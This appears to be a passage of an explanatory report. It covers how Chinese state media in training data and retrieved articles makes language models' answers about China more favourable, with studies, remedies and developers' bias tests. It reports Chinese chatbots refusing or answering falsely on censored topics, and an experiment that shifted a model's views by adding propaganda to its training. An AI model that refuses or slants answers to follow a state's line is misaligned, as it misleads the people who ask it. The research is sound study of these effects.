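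State media can supply a much larger share of web text in a small language than in Chinese. Using the WorldStateMedia dataset, Li and colleagues found that state media outlets, counted regardless of country, supply 8.3% of Turkmen pages in FineWeb-2 and 0.2% of Chinese pages. The share is 7.7% for Norwegian Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, but all of it comes from editorially independent outlets, so a large share of publicly funded news does not necessarily mean that the government controls much of the news.

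Text from Chinese chatbots cannot have caused the original gap. Waight and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 in November 2023, only months after China's first substantial wave of chatbots, and the model's training text was older still. Chatbot text could have contributed to the newer models' answers, but no study has measured how much of it their training data contains. Even if it did, the state would still be part of the cause, because Chinese rules govern what those chatbots may write.

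### Vaccine schedules

Local institutions can also affect a model's answers without controlling the press. Waight and colleagues studied the ages at which governments recommend childhood vaccinations. Health authorities publish these schedules in the local language, and other sites repeat them, much as they repeat official political phrases.

The team collected 1,128 recommendations from 59 countries, each for one dose of one vaccine. For each one, they asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus in that country's main language how many months old a child should be for the dose. They counted an answer as correct only if it gave the exact month recommended.

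The models most often gave the American schedule, whatever the language. GPT-4 did so 77.8% of the time, GPT-4o 68.8% and Claude 3 Opus 64.8%. The team then looked only at the 487 recommendations that differ from the American ones, because otherwise a local answer and an American one would look the same. They estimated how often GPT-4o gave the local schedule, depending on how many of the language's speakers live in the country:

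| Share of the language's speakers in the country | Local schedule given |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 98% | 16.8% |

This supports the idea that an institution has more influence on answers in a language that is mostly its own. In some cases the models cited the country's health ministry as their source without being asked. But the effect is modest, and the American schedule remained far more common than the local one. The result is not evidence about censorship or propaganda. The institution's influence made the answer more accurate for local families, but a government's influence on answers about its own record may make them less accurate.

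### The argument from the best explanation

Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but they argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. They rely on this argument because they could not run the decisive experiment, which would be to train two copies of a commercial model, one with state-influenced text and one without.

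The strength of such an argument depends on how well each finding distinguishes between the explanations. One can write this as:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the finding if state control is the cause ÷ chance of the finding if the rival is the cause)

The match rate in CulturaX is almost equally likely under both explanations, so it barely changes the odds between them. It shows that state text is available to developers, which is a necessary step in the argument, but 1.64% of the pages would match even if post-training caused the whole gap. The same is largely true of memorized phrases.

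The Llama experiment and the 37-country study are better at distinguishing between possible causes. In the experiment, every version of the model received the same post-training, so the differences had to come from the Chinese text. Across countries, the favourable gap varied with press freedom and mostly disappeared on questions about the placebo countries. However, the audits are not fully independent evidence, because they share many questions, translations and model judges.

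Li and colleagues, a separate team, also found some supporting evidence. When they let models consult a country's state media while answering questions about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The shift was largest for English-language outlets aimed at foreigners. This shows that models can pick up a government's position from text they consult, though training on the same text may have a weaker effect.

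### What the referees said

*Nature* published the referees' reports with the paper. The most critical referee considered the main finding robust but unsurprising, since models are known to copy their training data. The referee also pointed to earlier studies that had found political differences between languages. The team replied that it isn't obvious a model will show such differences, because it uses many of the same weights for all languages. They said their contribution was to measure the effect and connect it to propaganda.

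The same referee objected that the Llama experiment used a small model and an unrealistic concentration of propaganda. The team answered that state text is not so scarce on the subjects that matter, such as political institutions, and that the propaganda was not the last text in the model's training, because post-training followed it. But they agreed that nobody can reproduce commercial training without access to a company's systems. In the second round of review, the referee asked only for a clearer account of what was new.

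The referee also observed that GPT-4o was somewhat more favourable to the United States in Chinese than in English, which suggests that its Chinese answers may be more favourable in general. The team replied that the average for the United States across all four models was almost exactly 50%, and that the gap for China was much larger. Some of GPT-4o's 84% may still reflect a generally more favourable tone in Chinese.

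### How this compares with direct control of a model

A government can affect a model much more by regulating its developer. Waight and colleagues compared answers from DeepSeek-R1, built in China, with those from GPT-4o. A judge found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek-R1 was also much more favourable to Russia and North Korea, while GPT-4o was more favourable to the United States, Germany and Britain.

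For comparison, GPT-4o's Chinese answers beat its English answers on 84% of the questions about China. The odds are about 5 to 1 between GPT-4o's two languages and 99 to 1 between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. Either difference could be consistent but small, and GPT-4o also judged both comparisons. DeepSeek-R1 may have trained on more Chinese text than GPT-4o, so the 99% probably reflects some influence from training text as well as regulation.

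Pan and Xu tried to separate the two. They put their 145 questions to four models from China and five from the United States, usually 100 times each. They drew the questions from events that censors had suppressed on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were also false, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

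If censored training text caused these refusals, the models should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. They did, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, so Pan and Xu conclude that training text may contribute but cannot alone explain the whole difference. The Chinese and American models were much more alike on 30 less sensitive questions, which also suggests deliberate restrictions. ChatGLM, the only one of the four Chinese models released before China's rules for chatbots took effect in August 2023, refused least. However, its academic origins may explain that, and Pan and Xu stress that their study does not prove that regulation is the cause.

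The language comparison provides less evidence about models built outside China. The American models almost never refused, so censored text could have produced a large difference between their Chinese and English refusal rates only by making them refuse much more often in Chinese. Comparing languages, like comparing the two Chinese scripts, can also underestimate the influence of training text, because Chinese state news made the Llama model's English answers more favourable too.

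## What could developers change, and would it work?

Developers could filter state-written text out of the training data, add other Chinese text, train models to give the same answer in every language, or label each text with its source. Waight et al. and Ahmed et al. both want developers to take more care with training data, but neither team tested a remedy, so the evidence for each one comes from related experiments.

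### Blocking state websites

The simplest filter is a list of web addresses. The makers of CulturaX already used one against pornography and hacking sites, and a developer could add Chinese government and news sites at almost no expense. But this would miss about 88% of the pages that share wording with state-coordinated media, because they are on other sites. The known sites hold 12.2% of the matching pages and 7.64% of all Chinese pages, so blocking them would barely change the match rate:

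new match rate = 1.64% × (1 − 0.122) ÷ (1 − 0.0764) ≈ 1.56%

The block would also remove a lot of unscripted state text, which the match rate does not count.

The main drawback of removing state-written pages is that the model would lose useful knowledge. Pages from gov.cn and the courts' site make up 1.65% of Chinese CulturaX, or about 3 million pages, and many of them probably contain laws, regulations and court reports. Someone who asks in Chinese how to register a company needs the official rule, and a model trained without those pages would have to learn it from other people's summaries. A model also cannot explain what the Party announced at a meeting if the announcement was not in its training data. A developer could keep the laws and remove the speeches and news, but a list of site addresses cannot separate them when they are on the same site.

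### Matching the wording

A developer could instead repeat Waight and colleagues' search and delete every page that matches. This would catch scripts that a company or a fiction site had reposted. It would remove only 1.64% of the Chinese pages overall, but nearly a quarter of those about the Party's plenary sessions. Most matching pages contain official wording among other material, so cutting only the matching passage would keep the rest. The developer would have to keep collecting new scripts, and the search would still miss paraphrases and short quotations.

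Such a filter would probably leave some of the slant in place. In the Llama experiment, even the copy trained on CulturaX pages with little or no state wording, roughly what a filtered corpus would contain, became more favourable to China. The experiment did not include unfiltered CulturaX pages, so it cannot show how much difference removing the 1.64% would make.

A milder option is to keep one copy of each text and delete the repeats, which should weaken memorized slogans. FineWeb, the English counterpart of FineWeb-2, still contains many repeats because its makers removed copies within each snapshot of Common Crawl but not between snapshots. Li and colleagues found 79 million state media pages in it but only 21 million different addresses, so each address appears almost four times on average. When they compared 3,000 articles with repeated addresses, 59% were identical. FineWeb's makers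 left these copies in because models performed worse after training on text with the copies removed across all snapshots.

Keeping only one page per address helps less in Chinese. In FineWeb-2, which contains the Chinese pages, it reduces the number of state media pages in all languages only from 39 million to 37 million. Most of the remaining repetition must come from different sites that carry the same wording.

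Removing this text's influence after training may be no easier. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers cannot easily undo the effect of particular training text without damaging the model.

### Adding what censorship removed

Filtering can't restore text that censors deleted. Suppose a corpus has 100 pages about a protest, of which 90 repeat the official account and 10 come from newspapers abroad. Filtering out the 90 leaves only the foreign reports, and the posts that witnesses wrote and censors deleted are still missing. If there were no foreign reports, the filter would leave nothing about the protest.

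Ahmed and colleagues advise developers to remove sanitized text from their training data. Taken literally, this would mean discarding most of the mainland web, including recipes and football reports. Adding Chinese text from Taiwan, Hong Kong and the diaspora, or from archives of deleted posts, seems more practical.

Developers could also repeat the uncensored text they already have. In Ko's sample of FineWeb-2, about 15% of the Chinese pages were in Traditional characters. Showing the model each of those pages three times would raise their share to about 35% (45 ÷ (85 + 45)). The model would memorize more of their text and pick up more of any political slant in it.

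Indirect evidence suggests that adding text works. Tice and colleagues greatly reduced a model's misaligned behaviour by adding documents about well-behaved AI to its pretraining data. In Lyu and colleagues' vocabulary test, Breeze, a model for Traditional Chinese, was the only model that did not do significantly better in Simplified Chinese. But neither result concerns political opinions about China.

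Text in traditional characters can still be censored. The WorldStateMedia dataset classes all 272,000 of its non-English pages from Hong Kong's state and public media as government-controlled. It has 139,000 such pages from Taiwan, nearly all from independent outlets. These counts leave out private newspapers, which could supply much more text.

The added text might also have little effect on answers to people who write in Simplified characters. Ko found that one model gave nearly opposite answers about Taiwan's status in Simplified and Traditional characters, so what a model learns in one script does not reliably carry over to the other. Developers could use software to convert the Taiwanese pages to Simplified characters with little effort, then train on both versions. A small experiment would show whether this changes the answers.

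### Making the languages agree

A developer could ask a model the same question in several languages during post-training and reward it when the answers have the same content. A developer could also have the system translate each user's Chinese question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. Ahmed and colleagues recommend that developers of models for worldwide use make sure the models' abilities do not vary widely between languages. In their tests, English prompts reduced the difference between the scripts for most models but did not remove it.

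Waight and colleagues warn that forcing a model's English and Chinese answers to agree would remove "just a visible symptom" of state influence. Suppose a judge rates how favourable a model's answers about China's legislature are from 0 to 10, and the English answer scores 4 and the Chinese one 7. Training could bring both to 4, 5.5 or 7. Each would close the gap, but at 7 the state's influence would have spread to English readers. DeepSeek V4 Pro already resembles this last case, since its answers are very favourable in both languages.

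If a model gave the same answers in every language, the influence would also be harder to detect. Most audits of commercial models compare answers in one language with answers in another, so they would miss a slant that is the same in all of them. Researchers would have to check answers against facts or against other models.

Using English as the common standard has its own drawback, because English text about a country often comes from outsiders. In the vaccine study, the models usually gave the American schedule even to people who asked in another country's language. More post-training in Chinese may be a better choice, since in the Llama experiment Chinese instructions weakened the effect of the added text.

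### Labelling sources

Waight and colleagues' deeper worry is that training separates a claim from its source, so government rhetoric reaches users as if it were neutral information. Developers could address this directly by starting each training document with a label that names the publisher and who controls that publisher. The model might then learn that a claim is typical of Xinhua without learning to repeat it as fact. Labeling would also let developers keep laws and official statements in the corpus.

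WorldStateMedia already provides labels of this kind. But a company website that reposts a script would get the company's label, so the developer would also need to search for matching wording. Mislabelling a page would do less harm than wrongly filtering it out, because the page would stay in the corpus. The labels also need regular updates, as when Voice of America's parent agency was reclassified in 2025. Neither Waight and colleagues nor Li and colleagues trained a model on labelled text, so it is uncertain how much labels would change a model's answers.

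### What developers test

Developers have said little about the findings on Chinese state media. Osmonbekov reported that Meta declined *Fortune*'s request for comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. But Anthropic and OpenAI have published their own tests of political bias.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains requests for help with the same issue from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing views and whether it refused.

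| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic also trains Claude towards traits such as discussing politics objectively, and gives it written instructions in its chat product to be even-handed. The company acknowledges that its political test focused mainly on current American politics and did not assess other countries' politics. It used the same 1,350 pairs in its June 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety) for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports there that its tests on eating disorders covered several languages, but it names no language for the political test.

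OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics drawn from American party platforms and cultural debates. Each topic has five questions, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, including whether the tested model stated political opinions as its own or covered only one side of an issue. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier models, and estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in actual use show signs of political bias.

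OpenAI began testing for bias in American English and says that early results show the same main types of bias in other regions. The amount of bias could still differ, and a model could still describe China's government differently in Chinese and English. Neither company's account includes a result for Chinese.

Translating these tests into Chinese would only partly help. Anthropic's method checks whether a model helps both sides equally, so a model that writes equally good essays for and against China's legislature could score perfectly and still give a flattering description when asked what the legislature does. OpenAI's check for one-sided coverage might catch that description, but only if the test included questions about Chinese politics and its grader could identify what the answer left out.

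A separate Anthropic study found that Claude emphasizes different values in English than in Chinese, Portuguese or Indonesian. The largest variation was in how far Claude favoured warmth over rigour, which is little evidence of how it treats governments. The Decoder points out that such differences could be a desirable adaptation to each language's speakers or an unintended effect of training.

### Independent publishers are blocking crawlers

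Adding independent news to the training data depends on whether publishers allow it. A website can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers to stay away, but each crawler's operator decides whether to obey. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* cites Anthropic's statement that its crawler follows robots.txt.

Li and colleagues found signs of this blocking in FineWeb's English snapshots. Among pages from state and public media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. It jumped from 36% to 60% between two consecutive snapshots in 2016 because the number of controlled pages more than doubled. It jumped again starting in 2024 because the number of pages from independent outlets fell to a fraction of its earlier level, while the number of controlled pages changed much less. The team attributes that drop to publishers opting out of crawling.

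The 93% needs some context, because state and public media together shrank from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying these figures by each group's share gives a clearer picture:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government-controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent public outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the whole corpus thus grew little, while public broadcasters such as the BBC almost disappeared from it. The team applied the 2025 labels to every year, but the 2022 labels give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. The figures do not cover private newspapers, and there is no such series for Chinese. Chinese state sites appear to remain open to crawlers, since Ahmed and colleagues found nearly all those on their list in Common Crawl. If independent Chinese-language publishers block crawlers too, developers may have to pay for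 their articles.

### State media at answer time

Many chatbots search for documents and read them before answering, so state text can affect an answer even if the training data contains none. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as whether Crimea belongs to Russia or Ukraine. They asked each question in English and in the claimants' languages, and gave four models the state media articles closest to the question. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B.

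In one setup, a model read only articles from the country whose language the question was in. The answers moved towards that country's claims, and the team measured the resulting split between languages by how often the answers agreed with Wikipedia:

bias = (agreement in the controlling country's language − agreement in the other claimants' languages) ÷ agreement in the other claimants' languages

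If answers agree with Wikipedia 80% of the time in the controlling country's language and 40% in the others, the bias is 100%. The bias exceeded 100% for Llama and Command-R when given English-language state media, which governments aim at foreigners. Those articles may be more slanted than domestic ones, or the models may adopt claims more readily from English text. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

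In another setup, the models received articles from all the claimants together. Every model answered more consistently across languages than when it received only one country's articles, but its English answers agreed with Wikipedia least often in this setup. More consistent answers can therefore be less accurate, at least by this measure. But Wikipedia is an imperfect standard for disputed territory, and answers based on several governments' arguments may reasonably differ from it.

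Restricting a model to one government's articles is an extreme test, since an ordinary web search usually returns a mixture. Still, if a developer cleaned only the pretraining data, state-written text could still reach the model through search. Search results are easier to manage than training text in one respect, because the system has each page's address and can label the source or look for a competing account before it answers. OpenAI left answers that use web search out of its political bias test because they depend on separate systems for finding and choosing sources.
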